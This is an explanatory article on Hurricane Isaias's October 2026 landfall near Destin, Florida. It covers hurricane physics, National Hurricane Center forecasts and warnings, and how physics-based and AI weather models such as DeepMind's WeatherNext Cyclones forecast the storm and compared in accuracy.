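# Hurricane Isaias (2026): forecast, warnings, landfall near Destin, Florida, and damage

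## Hurricanes, official warnings and the northern Gulf Coast

Hurricane Isaias made landfall near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, at about 8:30 pm Central time on Friday 9 October 2026, as a Category 2 storm with sustained winds of 105 mph. By 11 October at least four people had died and outages had reached 900,000 in Florida and Alabama, according to FireRescue1's *Hurricane Isaias kills at least 4, knocks out power to 900,000* (2026). The death toll later rose to at least nine.

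Atlantic storm names rotate through six lists, so the name Isaias had been used before. Popular Science's *Hurricane Isaias marks one of the earliest hurricane seasons ever* is about the earlier storm, which struck the Carolinas in August 2020.

### Heat, wind shear and the right-hand side

A hurricane gets its energy from the heat of the sea. Where the surface water is warmer than about 80°F (26.5°C), a lot of it evaporates, and the vapour carries heat upward. Near the storm's centre, the moist air rises in thunderstorms, cools and condenses into cloud and rain, releasing the heat high above the sea. Warm air is light, so the surface pressure beneath it falls. More air flows in, and the Earth's rotation bends it into a spiral, anticlockwise in the northern hemisphere. The faster wind evaporates more water, and the cycle repeats. Over land, the supply of vapour stops and the winds usually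 drop within hours.

Wind shear, the difference in wind speed or direction between the lower and upper atmosphere, can break the feedback loop that sustains a hurricane. A hurricane is a column of rotating air several miles tall, and it tilts if the wind at the top differs from the wind at the bottom. The released heat then no longer sits above the surface centre, dry air enters from the side, and the thunderstorms cluster on one flank.

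Both influences affected Isaias, one after the other. In the week of landfall, The Eyewall's *Hurricane Isaias is strengthening, and should have broad impacts*, a running commentary by meteorologists, reported that the central Gulf of Mexico was a few degrees Fahrenheit warmer than normal for early October. It also forecast that shear would stay low until the storm was within about a day of the coast and then rise sharply.

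The strongest winds are usually to the right of the centre's path, relative to the storm's direction of travel. If a storm's winds circle at 90 mph while the whole system moves north at 15 mph, the two motions combine on the eastern side to produce winds of about 105 mph at the ground. On the western side they oppose each other, and the winds are about 75 mph. Real storms have this asymmetry too, but the calculation is only approximate because the forward speed seldom adds in full and wind shear also shifts the strongest winds. The sustained wind in an official bulletin is the highest anywhere in the storm, so it already includes the effect of forward motion, and most places that a hurricane crosses never experience winds that strong.

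Storm surge, the rise of the sea above the normal tide, differs even more between the two sides of a hurricane. When a hurricane reaches a south-facing coast from the Gulf, winds to the right of the centre push water against the shore, while winds to the left blow out to sea and can drain a bay.

Low pressure also raises the sea, by about one centimetre for each millibar below normal. The Eyewall reported that the pressure at the centre of Isaias was 975 millibars on the morning of Thursday 8 October, compared with a normal value near 1,013. That difference raises the water by about 38 centimetres, or 15 inches. The forecast at the time was for a peak surge of 5 to 7 feet, so most of it had to come from the wind.

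The height to which wind can push water depends heavily on the water's depth. A steady onshore wind tilts the sea surface up towards the land. The tilt is proportional to the wind's drag divided by the depth, so halving the depth doubles the tilt. A wide, shallow shelf therefore produces a higher surge than a steep one under the same storm. The storm's size also matters, because a broad wind field pushes on more water for longer.

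The exact landfall point matters a great deal because a shift of forty miles can move a town from the onshore side to the offshore side. Two days before Isaias arrived, physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, still favoured landfall in Louisiana or Mississippi. AI weather models, which learn from past weather, favoured the coast from Mobile to Destin.

### What a category measures

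A storm becomes a hurricane when its sustained winds reach 74 mph (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Sustained wind is the highest one-minute average at 10 metres above the surface; gusts are shorter and stronger. The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by wind speed. In the table, the wind ranges for the top four categories come from Newsday, and the last column gives the official description of the damage such winds cause.

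| Category | Sustained wind (mph) | Expected wind damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | Some |
| 2 | 96–110 | Extensive |
| 3 ("major") | 111–129 | Devastating |
| 4 ("major") | 130–156 | Catastrophic |
| 5 ("major") | 157 and above | Catastrophic |

The force of wind on a wall or roof grows with the square of the wind speed. A strong Category 2 hurricane with 105 mph winds therefore exerts about twice the force of a weak Category 1 with 74 mph winds, although they are only one category apart.

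The Saffir-Simpson scale used to list a range of surge heights for each hurricane category, but the government dropped them in 2010 because they were misleading people. Hurricane Ike reached Texas in 2008 as a Category 2 with a surge of 15 to 20 feet, whereas Charley, a small Category 4, had brought only 6 to 8 feet to south-west Florida in 2004. A surge also doesn't shrink as soon as the wind weakens, because the water is already moving. Katrina weakened from a Category 5 over the open Gulf in 2005 to a Category 3 at landfall, but its surge still reached about 28 feet on part of the Mississippi coast. Isaias also weakened on its approach, from Category 3 to Category 2, as Ynetnews' *First hurricane to hit US in two years* (2026) reported on the night of landfall.

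Rain has even less to do with the category. It depends mostly on how much moisture the storm carries and how slowly it moves. Klos (2026) told Gulf Coast viewers three days ahead, in *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf*, that heavy rain and flooding were possible whatever strength the storm reached.

### The National Hurricane Center and its alerts

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami issues the US government's official forecasts, watches and warnings for Atlantic hurricanes. It is part of the National Weather Service, which belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

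Once a storm forms, the NHC works in six-hour cycles. Forecasters first determine its position and strength from satellites, radar, buoys and, near land, aircraft that fly through the centre. One of the two US squadrons that fly these missions is an Air Force Reserve unit based in Biloxi, Mississippi, on the coast that Isaias threatened. The forecasters then compare the output of many models, settle on a forecast for up to five days ahead, consult the local weather offices, and publish. In October the NHC issues full advisories at 4 am, 10 am, 4 pm and 10 pm Central time. When alerts are in effect for a coast, it adds a shorter update midway between full advisories, and it can issue a special advisory at any hour if something important changes.

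Each advisory separately forecasts a storm's track (the path of its centre) and its intensity (the strength of its sustained wind). A storm can follow its forecast track closely and still arrive much stronger or weaker than predicted.

The best-known product is the forecast cone. The NHC draws it by placing a circle around the predicted position of the storm's centre at each forecast time, then joining the circles. Each circle is just large enough to have contained the actual centre in two-thirds of the NHC's forecasts over the previous five years. If forecasts remain as accurate as they have been, the centre will be outside the circle at a given hour about a third of the time. Because the circles are based on past errors, the cone is equally wide whether the models' predicted tracks match or are hundreds of miles apart. The cone also doesn't show the storm's size, and surge, rain and damaging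 wind regularly occur well outside it.

Watches and warnings cover named stretches of coast. A hurricane watch means that hurricane conditions are possible there, and a hurricane warning means that they are expected. The standard lead times are 48 hours for a watch and 36 for a warning, measured back from the expected arrival of tropical-storm-force winds (39 mph and above). These winds can arrive half a day before the storm's centre, and they make it dangerous to board up windows from a ladder or to be on a high bridge. If they are due at noon on a Friday, the watch should be out by noon on Wednesday and the warning by midnight that night. Storm surge watches and warnings are separate alerts with the same lead times.

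Isaias became a tropical depression, the stage before a named storm, on Tuesday afternoon, just over three days before landfall. The standard time to issue a watch therefore came less than a day after the first advisory.

Local offices of the National Weather Service use the NHC's forecast to write more detailed forecasts for their own counties, and they issue flash flood and tornado warnings. NOAA's *#Isaias resources* (2026), a page the agency posted on 7 October, directed readers to the offices in New Orleans, Mobile and Tallahassee, among others.

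State and county officials can order evacuations, but none of these offices can. Officials weigh the forecast against the time needed to empty an area, and may have to decide before a warning is issued. They generally order people out by zone, based on the risk of surge. The Eyewall explained the reasoning at the start of the season, "You run from the water and hide from the wind." Staying in a solid house on high ground may be reasonable in a Category 2 wind, but no house is a good shelter from nine feet of seawater. The main exception is people who depend on electrical medical equipment, for whom a long power cut is reason enough to leave.

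### The coast from Mississippi to the Florida Panhandle

The coast from Mississippi to Destin runs roughly west to east and faces south, so the right side of a storm moving north from the Gulf is its eastern side. Low, sandy barrier islands lie off much of this coast, with sounds and bays behind them.

Mississippi's islands lie up to ten miles offshore. The water between them and the mainland towns of Gulfport and Biloxi is shallow, as is the shelf beyond, and this coast has some of the worst storm surge in the United States. In Alabama, Mobile Bay runs about 30 miles inland to the city of Mobile and averages about 10 feet deep. A hurricane that passes just west of the bay pushes Gulf water into it, while one that passes to the east tends to push water out.

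High-rise flats and hotels line the beach east of Mobile Bay, at Gulf Shores and Orange Beach in Alabama and at Perdido Key, Pensacola Beach, Destin and Panama City Beach in Florida. Deep water comes closer to shore around Pensacola and Destin than it does off Mississippi, which limits the surge somewhat but lets larger waves reach the beach. Destin occupies a narrow strip between the Gulf and Choctawhatchee Bay. It has about 14,000 residents and, in season, several times as many visitors. The routes out are a few bridges and one main coastal highway. Pensacola is about 40 miles west of Destin, and Mobile is farther west, so the landfall near Destin put both cities on the weaker side of the storm.

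Two recent hurricanes had damaged this coast in different ways. Michael made landfall near Mexico Beach, about 70 miles east of Destin, on 10 October 2018. It had grown from a tropical depression to a Category 5 hurricane with 160 mph winds in less than four days. Wind and a storm surge of 9 to 14 feet destroyed most of Mexico Beach, and the wind flattened forests far inland.

Sally made landfall at Gulf Shores, about 70 miles west of Destin, on 16 September 2020. Like Isaias, it was a Category 2 hurricane, but it moved ashore at a walking pace and dropped more than 20 inches of rain in places. Construction barges broke loose in Pensacola Bay and wrecked part of the main bridge, which stayed shut for more than eight months.

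### The 2026 season before Isaias

An average Atlantic season has 14 named storms, seven hurricanes and three major hurricanes, according to FOX Weather's *2026 Atlantic hurricane season nears historic territory for latest first hurricane* (2026). None of the eight named storms before Isaias in 2026 became a hurricane. Fay came closest, with 70 mph winds in September.

The main cause was El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that changes winds far beyond it. During the strong El Niño of 2015, NOAA (2015) wrote that it brought the Atlantic stronger wind shear and sinking, drier, more stable air, all of which make it harder for storms to form and grow. The 2026 El Niño was also very strong, and wind shear over the Caribbean in July was the highest since measurements began in 1979.

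In May, NOAA predicted a quiet season, with 8 to 14 named storms and 3 to 6 hurricanes. The season ended with ten named storms, and Isaias was the only hurricane. Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, quotes the agency's administrator, Neil Jacobs, on how accurately it had predicted El Niño months in advance. Jacobs's claim is fair for El Niño, but the hurricane count fell below even the revised range of 2 to 6 that NOAA published in August. Seasonal totals are also of little use to any one town. The Eyewall had warned in its preview that a quiet Atlantic does not mean a quiet year for a coast that one or two storms threaten.

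News coverage credited Isaias with two records, one of them for lateness. CBS News' *Isaias becomes first hurricane of 2026 Atlantic season, threatens northern Gulf Coast* (2026) reported that the storm became a hurricane late on Wednesday 7 October. It was already 8 October in Universal Time, which meteorologists use for their records. Martins (2026) reported in *O Atlântico esperou 121 anos para voltar a ter o primeiro furacão* that this date ties the season with 1905 for the latest first hurricane.

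Isaias therefore tied with 1905 for the latest first hurricane of a season, but the data for 1905 are poor. Nobody had satellites or aircraft to watch the ocean then, and an earlier hurricane that met no ship could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison also leaves out 1907 and 1914, which have no known hurricanes. The satellite-era record is much more reliable. The previous latest date since the 1960s was 11 September, in 2002 and 2013, and Isaias beat it by almost four weeks.

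The other claim was that no hurricane had struck the United States for two years. For Atlantic hurricanes, this is correct almost to the hour. Milton hit Florida on the evening of 9 October 2024, and McNoldy (2025) confirms that none made US landfall in 2025. The gap is unusual but not a record, since more than two years also passed between Arthur in July 2014 and Hermine in September 2016. No hurricane had made landfall on the coast between Gulf Shores and Destin since Sally, six years earlier.

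## The forecasting models in use by October 2026

By October 2026, NHC forecasters were using both physics-based models and AI weather models. The leading AI models depend on a physics-based system for their starting conditions and most of their training data.

### How a physics-based model forecasts a hurricane

A forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Satellites, balloons, buoys and aircraft take measurements at scattered places, with large gaps over the sea. To fill the gaps, a program takes the forecast the model made a few hours earlier and adjusts it towards the new measurements, more strongly where those measurements are reliable. The result, called the "analysis", is a complete set of values for wind, temperature, humidity and pressure on a three-dimensional grid.

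The model then moves forward a few minutes at a time. At each step, it calculates how pressure differences accelerate the air in each grid box, how much heat and moisture enter from neighbouring boxes, and what the new values will be. The next step starts from those values. A five-day forecast takes 960 steps if each covers seven and a half minutes. Most grids are too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms, so the model uses approximate formulas to estimate their average effect on each box.

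A hurricane's track depends mainly on air currents hundreds of miles across, which global models reproduce well with grid boxes roughly 10 to 25 km wide. Its intensity depends much more on the ring of thunderstorms around the eye. Regional models such as NOAA's Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS) therefore cover the storm with grid boxes about 2 km wide, which would take far too much computing time for the whole globe. After the run, a tracking program finds the storm's centre at each forecast time and records its position and the strongest wind nearby.

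Small errors in the analysis grow with time, so forecasting centres also run ensembles. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) repeats its forecast 50 times from slightly different starting points and with small random changes to the approximate formulas. The steering currents are fairly predictable if the 50 tracks stay close together, but a wide spread gives a forecaster good reason to distrust any single track.

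All this takes hours, so the newest run is usually not ready in time for the advisory. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the NHC's yearly review of its own accuracy, gives the example of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US global model. The run starting from 7 am Central time conditions is ready at about 11 am, an hour after the 10 am advisory. Forecasters instead take the 1 am run and adjust it to match the storm's observed position and wind at 7 am. If the 1 am run placed the storm 20 miles too far west at 7 am, they move the rest of the track about 20 miles east.

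### How DeepMind's model makes a forecast

Google DeepMind's cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, is a functional generative network, a design named by Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. Its input is two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. Each snapshot contains about 87 million values, covering six variables at 13 levels of the atmosphere and six more at the surface, for points about 28 km apart. The network predicts the next snapshot, six hours later, and that prediction becomes part of the input for the following step. A five-day forecast therefore takes 20 steps, while the physics-based model needed hundreds.

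The network has about 180 million adjustable numbers, set by training, and uses no equations of motion. DeepMind first trained it on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a single modern physics-based model. It then continued training on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 onwards, because the network receives these as input in real use.

In training, the network made two different forecasts of the same situation, and DeepMind scored the pair separately at every point and for every variable. For predictions x₁ and x₂ and a true value y, the penalty is

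½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

If both predictions lie on the same side of the truth, the penalty equals the distance from the truth to the nearer one. If they lie on opposite sides, it is zero. For a true wind of 50 mph, predictions of 40 and 44 mph give a penalty of 6, while 44 and 53 give zero. Wild guesses in both directions still raise the average penalty, because many pairs will land on the same side with both members far off. The average penalty is lowest when the network's forecasts vary about as much as its real uncertainty warrants. In the last stages of training, DeepMind scored chains of up to eight forecast steps, or two days, so that the network also learned to limit errors that build up.

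The ensemble's forecasts differ for two reasons. DeepMind trained four networks separately, from different random starting values, and each supplies an equal share of the forecasts. Within each network, 32 new random numbers at every step slightly change the internal settings, and the same numbers affect the whole globe. One draw might therefore move a trough of low pressure eastward together with the hurricane it steers, whereas separate noise at each point would produce weather that doesn't fit together. The training score doesn't measure whether neighbouring points agree. Alet and colleagues suggest that the shared random numbers are the likely reason they do, but call this explanation speculative.

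In that first version, a separate tracking program found the hurricanes in the predicted weather, much as it would for a physics-based model. This method predicts a hurricane's position better than its wind speed. The strongest winds may fill a ring only a few miles wide, so an average over a 28 km box understates them. A network trained only on such averages tends to predict storms that are too weak.

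WeatherNext Cyclones deals with this by also training on storm records. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), an article that accompanied the model's publication in *Nature*, reports that the model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of weather data and the histories of almost 5,000 storms. Those histories come from IBTrACS, an international archive of experts' estimates of each storm's position and maximum wind, so the model can learn which coarse patterns usually accompany, say, a 120 mph hurricane.

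The model card for a converted copy of the network, Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, lists 16 extra quantities that the network predicts at each grid point. They include whether a cyclone exists there, its central pressure, its maximum wind, and how far winds of three strengths extend in each quadrant. A tracker joins the likely cyclone positions into a path, and the predicted maximum wind along that path is the intensity forecast. The network estimates these quantities from the predicted weather at each step and does not use them as input to the next step.

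This last stage can probably still be improved. In *TC-Next*, Wang and Chen (2026) used their own network to extract storms from the ordinary weather fields that DeepMind's model had predicted for the western Pacific in 2025. Their average intensity errors were lower than those of DeepMind's own tracker at every lead time they tested, from 6 to 24 hours. However, their network also used infrared satellite images, so some of the improvement may have come from the images rather than from a better way of extracting storms.

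A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and all the members of an ensemble can run at the same time. The minute does not include the wait for ECMWF's analysis, which the model needs to start.

### The version behind GDMI

GDMI is the NHC's label for the average forecast of DeepMind's ensemble, after some processing by the NHC. Hugging Face identifies the model behind it in the 2025 season as WeatherNext Cyclones, which has the public name FNV3 and was trained on data through 2024. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, lists a closely related label, FNV3P2, as "Weathernext 2 Cyclones". Names like these cause most of the confusion over versions.

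The model behind GDMI in October 2026 was most likely still WeatherNext Cyclones, now with 1,000 ensemble members instead of 50. Google DeepMind announced the larger ensemble in August as part of its work with the NHC that year. A Google developer guide, current in September, also names WeatherNext Cyclones as the model that tracks storms on Weather Lab, the company's public forecast site. That month, the site also showed experimental cyclone tracks from WeatherNext 3, a newer 64-member system. Neither Google nor the NHC has specified which release supplied GDMI during Isaias.

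The larger ensemble makes little difference to GDMI, since an average of 50 forecasts is already close to an average of 1,000, but it helps with rare outcomes. If a storm has a 1% chance of strengthening explosively, an ensemble of 50 will contain no such case about 60% of the time, while an ensemble of 1,000 will usually contain around ten.

### HCCA, the weighted blend

An average of several models is usually more accurate than most of those models, because their errors partly cancel. The HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), named after NOAA's Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program, also combines several models. According to the paper that introduced it, *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach*, it forecasts both track and intensity by giving the models unequal weights derived from a set of training forecasts. According to *HCCA*, a page by a former NHC developer,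 the method also corrects each model's habitual bias.

Suppose that three models predict how far east of some fixed point a storm will be in two days. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | Forecast (miles east) | Usual past error | Corrected forecast | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 too far west | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | 20 | None | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| C | 100 | 10 too far east | 90 | 0.6 | 54 |
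| Blend | | | | 1.0 | 60 |

A plain average of the three original forecasts would be 40 miles. The blend is 20 miles farther east, almost entirely because model C did best in the training forecasts. Giving C more weight helps if its past success reflects real skill, but it increases the error if C did well because its storms were easy to forecast, or if the next storm is a kind it forecasts badly.

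HCCA was the most skilful model for forecasting Atlantic storm tracks up to 48 hours ahead in 2015, its first season. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in 2025 it was again the best of the NHC's main blends for Atlantic tracks at every lead time.

The published descriptions of HCCA don't show how heavily it drew on DeepMind's model in 2026. If GDMI was one of its inputs, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because HCCA's forecast would be partly based on DeepMind's.

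### The European and US AI ensembles

ECMWF has run an AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. The AI ensemble belongs to a family of models called AIFS and is trained with a score similar to DeepMind's. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry, a Miami hurricane specialist who has advised the NHC, reports that its 2025 track forecasts were about as accurate as DeepMind's and better than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. He found its intensity forecasts worse than a simple estimate from the average behaviour of past storms.

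Part of the trouble comes from the training. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compares versions of AIFS trained with and without long chains of the model's own predictions. Training on the chains improved the tracks but left storms far too weak. A version trained without them kept most of the gain in track accuracy, and its intensity errors were smaller than the physics-based model's beyond 36 hours. The weakening makes sense because point-by-point scoring counts a sharp eye in slightly the wrong place as an error twice, once where it is and once where it should have been, so a blurred storm is the safer prediction.

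*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) presents a correction that adjusts the wind speeds after the model has run. Lowry reports that it cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. But it applied only to the single AIFS forecast, so the ensemble that forecasters consulted during Isaias still had the same weakness in forecasting intensity.

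The US counterpart is AIGEFS, a 31-member ensemble that NOAA put into operation in December 2025. It is based on GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model that NOAA retrained on its own analyses. NOAA also combines the AIGEFS members with the 31 members of its physics-based ensemble to make a 62-member hybrid. When it launched the new models, NOAA said the single-forecast version predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than the GFS at longer lead times, but predicted intensity less accurately.

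### Accuracy before Isaias

The NHC first used AI models in real-time forecasting in 2025, which is also the best-documented season. Cangialosi and colleagues measured each forecast against the "best track", the NHC's careful reconstruction of each storm's path and strength. They compared models only when all of them had a forecast, so that none had an easier set of storms. They left out the first two Atlantic storms because GDMI was not available for them.

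The NHC's official Atlantic track errors that year averaged 20 nautical miles (23 miles) at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (186 miles) at five days. GDMI was slightly more accurate than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead, but HCCA and the other models were not. GDMI's lead over the physics-based models was larger. ECMWF's main model ranked near the middle up to 72 hours and did well at four and five days, while the GFS was among the least accurate.

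In the eastern Pacific, GDMI's advantage was larger and came at longer lead times. It was more accurate than the official forecasts and all the blends from 48 to 120 hours, in a comparison that excluded the first five storms. The official track forecasts there were the most accurate on record at most lead times.

GDMI's intensity forecasts for the Atlantic were about as accurate as the official ones. The season was hard to forecast, with 23 episodes of rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 35 mph in 24 hours. The NHC's average intensity error at 48 hours was 13.7 knots (16 mph), against a target of 10 knots. Over the three seasons to 2025, its forecasters still detected rapid intensification more often than any of the models they had in real time.

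These results are slightly less favorable to DeepMind than the figures that circulated as the season ended. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported preliminary scores by James Franklin, a retired NHC forecasting chief, that ranked DeepMind's model first for both track and intensity in both oceans. In the final review of the eastern Pacific, the blends had the best intensity forecasts overall, and GDMI led the individual models only up to 48 hours.

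NHC forecasters could consult GDMI when they made the official forecast, so the two are not fully independent. Local 10 reports that the model gave forecasters the confidence to predict an extreme storm early for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5. NOAA later ranked GDMI as the best model for Melissa's track, level with the official forecast or slightly better. Some of the NHC's accuracy in 2025 may therefore be due to DeepMind's model.

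Lowry published Franklin's figures for 2026 on 10 September. They cover the season through 6 September and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. GDMI had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model, and at five days it beat the official forecast by as much as 30%. If the official error were about the same as in 2025, a 30% reduction would be about 55 miles, enough to change which towns face the onshore wind. For intensity, HCCA was best and GDMI roughly matched the NHC. The comparison did not include the European physics-based model or the European AI model.

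Most of that sample probably came from the Pacific. The eastern Pacific had reached Norbert, the fourteenth name on its list, by the day Lowry's article appeared, while the Atlantic had only eight named storms before Isaias. Most of the 2025 Atlantic storms had also stayed outside the Gulf. So GDMI's real-time record before October 2026 was excellent but included very few storms like Isaias.

Google DeepMind's own test fills some of that gap, since it covers 2023 and 2024, when several hurricanes crossed the Gulf. WeatherNext Cyclones had an average five-day track error of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). DeepMind ran these forecasts after the storms, but for each test year it used a version trained only on data from earlier years. A developer can still make design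 choices with recent storms in mind, so the live results from 2025 and 2026 deserve more weight.

The three sets of figures share some contributors. Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin all co-wrote DeepMind's paper in *Nature*. This overlap is less worrying than it would be if scoring required judgement, because a track error is the distance between two published positions, which anyone can recalculate.

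### The "black box" objection

Meszaros (2026) interviewed Lowry and Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, for *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR. Lowry considers DeepMind's model the best hurricane model ever, but says that nobody knows why such models get a forecast right or wrong. McNoldy says this makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable", since they want to understand why a forecast is right.

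When a physics-based model forecasts a track too far west, a forecaster can often find the reason, such as an area of high pressure that is too strong, and can discount the next run if it has the same fault. DeepMind's model also produces full weather maps, so a forecaster can see which high-pressure area is steering its storm, but nobody can trace why the network put it there. Physics-based models are not fully transparent either, because they contain many approximate formulas and tuned constants, but their main equations apply to any storm. A network's reliability on a storm unlike those in its training data is much harder to judge in advance.

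Forecasters had long assumed that good intensity forecasts needed a very fine grid, and DeepMind concedes that the success of its 28 km model is an open research question. A smaller version with a 111 km grid also performs well, which is even harder to explain. Alet and colleagues also found an unexplained fault while developing the design. One of their trained networks produced a number of unstable forecasts, which they noticed in statistics of its output for 2022. Retraining from a different random start fixed the problem.

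Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, told Meszaros that the centre uses a blend of the best models because each storm poses different problems, and that people interpret the results before the public sees them. He particularly stressed continuity between forecasts. Models can change a lot from one run to the next, and it is difficult to plan an evacuation around a forecast that does the same. DeepMind's model also did this for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. Lowry found that it had by far the smallest track errors, but that its forecasts at first shifted much more than the official ones.

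If a sudden shift in the models turns out to be correct, a forecaster who moves only part of the way towards it will be wrong for another six or twelve hours. Lowry says the NHC knowingly accepts this drawback of keeping continuity between forecasts.

Brennan's answer limits the harm from an unexplained error but doesn't explain it. Blending works best when the models' forecasts scatter around what actually happens. When they split into two groups, as they did over Isaias, the average can fall on a stretch of coast where neither group predicts landfall, and forecasters have to decide which group to give more weight. They could examine the steering currents in both sets of forecasts, but any preference for DeepMind's would rest mostly on its past scores.

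## 5 to 8 October: formation and disagreement over the landfall point

### Monday and Tuesday: a disturbance becomes a depression

On Monday 5 October, the future Isaias was a broad area of low pressure in the south-western Gulf. According to *WeatherTiger’s Invest 92L Forecast Discussion for October 5th (PM)* (2026), a bulletin by the Florida meteorologist Truchelut, a weather front had moved south from the US coast and concentrated a large region of rotating air there. Wind readings suggested a weak centre somewhere north of Veracruz, Mexico. At 8 am the NHC gave the disturbance a 30% chance of developing into a tropical cyclone within two days and 70% within seven.

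By that afternoon the disturbance was organising faster, and farther south, than most models had predicted late the week before. Truchelut thought the latitude mattered because of wind shear. Shear was strong over the northern Gulf all week but much weaker in the far south, where the water was in the upper 80s Fahrenheit. The longer the disturbance stayed there, the stronger it could become before it headed for the coast.

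The models' forecasts already differed on how strong the storm would get and how fast it would move. Truchelut compared runs of DeepMind's ensemble and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble that both started from conditions at 1 am Central time on Monday. By early Saturday, DeepMind's simulated storms were stronger and had moved faster than ECMWF's. Other physics-based models were also starting to predict a tropical storm, but with a much lower peak intensity than the AI models predicted.

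Late in the previous week, though, the AI forecasts had backed away from predicting a storm, and they swung towards a strong one only over the weekend. Anyone who had followed them from the start had good reason to be wary on Monday. Truchelut himself would not yet say whether the coast would get a weakening hurricane or the remains of a tropical storm.

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) declared a tropical depression at 4 pm on Tuesday. Its *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026) placed the centre about 630 miles south-west of the mouth of the Mississippi, with 35 mph winds, drifting east at 5 mph. Forecasters expected it to keep moving east or east-north-east for two days, pass north of the Yucatán Peninsula on Thursday, turn north-east by Friday and approach the northern Gulf Coast that day. The first official forecast left the landfall point uncertain, and Klos reported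 a possible range from New Orleans to Panama City Beach, about 250 miles.

A DeepMind run from 7 am on Tuesday had the storm heading for the central Gulf Coast. *Tropical Depression 9 likely to threaten the central or eastern Gulf Coast* (Lanza, 2026) reported that evening that the run gave the storm a chance of about 90% of becoming a hurricane and 45% of becoming a major one. Lanza, a meteorologist who writes for The Eyewall, thought the storm was most likely to strike between Biloxi and Destin. He also expected dry autumn air to wrap into and weaken the storm's western half. That would make the difference between the storm's two sides even larger than usual, and an error in the forecast landfall point more serious.

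Google's 1,000-member ensemble gave slightly different odds. In 55% of its forecasts the storm peaked as a major hurricane, and in 22% it was still one at landfall. So in a third of them it reached at least Category 3 and then weakened below that before landfall, as Isaias did. Lanza describes this large ensemble as "not operational", which suggests that GDMI was still the average of a smaller set during the storm.

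### Why a stronger, faster storm would land farther east

A hurricane moves roughly with the average wind in the air around it. That wind was weak on Monday and Tuesday, but two weather systems were about to strengthen it. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) described both systems in *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), a technical note in which the forecaster on duty explained the reasoning behind an advisory.

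A ridge, an area of high pressure, lay east of the Bahamas and was growing westward. Air circulates clockwise around high pressure in the northern hemisphere, so the wind on a ridge's western side blows from the south. The ridge's growth strengthened this southerly wind over the eastern Gulf.

A trough, an elongated area of low pressure, lay on the other side, a few miles above the northern Gulf Coast. A disturbance arriving from the Rocky Mountains was expected to deepen it over east Texas. Air circulates anticlockwise around low pressure, so the wind on a trough's eastern side also tends to blow from the south. Between the two systems, Isaias would have to turn from its east-north-east course to north-east and then north.

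Truchelut had described nearly the same pattern on Monday, with a ridge strengthening east of Florida and a trough dipping into the southern Plains, so the turn north was expected. It was still uncertain how far east Isaias would get before it turned, and whether the trough would pull it back west before it reached land.

The storm's speed affects the first of these. Suppose one storm moves east-north-east at 8 mph for two days and another moves on the same heading at 6 mph. The faster one ends up about 80 miles farther east, nearly the distance from Mobile to Destin. If both then turn north at the same time, they come ashore that far apart.

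A slow storm would also arrive later, when the trough to its west was deeper. The NHC expected Isaias to bend slightly west after landfall, as the trough captured it and closed off into a separate low over the Tennessee Valley. If the trough captured Isaias while it was still over water, the storm could bend west before reaching the coast and hit Mississippi or Louisiana.

A storm's strength affects its track because it changes which winds steer it. A weak storm is shallow, so the winds in the lowest few miles push it along. A strong hurricane's thunderstorms reach eight miles or more, so winds much higher up push it as well. Over the Gulf that week, the wind shear was westerly at about 20 knots (23 mph), so the upper winds pushed more strongly from the west than the lower ones. A taller storm would therefore move farther east.

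These effects are consistent with the split in the forecasts. The AI models predicted a stronger, faster storm heading for Alabama or the Panhandle, and the physics-based models predicted a weaker, slower one heading for Louisiana or Mississippi. The effects may not fully explain the split, because models can also forecast the ridge and the trough differently. Forecaster Papin reported the split in discussion 7 without giving a cause.

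### Wednesday: the official track moves east

The depression became Tropical Storm Isaias at 4 am on Wednesday 7 October, when its winds reached 40 mph. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 3* (2026) put its forward speed at 8 mph, up from 5 mph twelve hours earlier. It had moved about 95 miles in that time, nearly all of it eastward. Forecasters now expected the turn to the north-east and north on Thursday and Friday, and predicted rapid strengthening.

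The official track at that hour had the storm "near Mobile" by Saturday, according to *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026) on Atmostorm, a site that republishes NHC data. That description is too loose to establish exactly where the NHC expected the centre to cross the coast. However, the official forecast was already east of the Louisiana and Mississippi landfalls in the physics-based models, before the shift that drew attention later that day.

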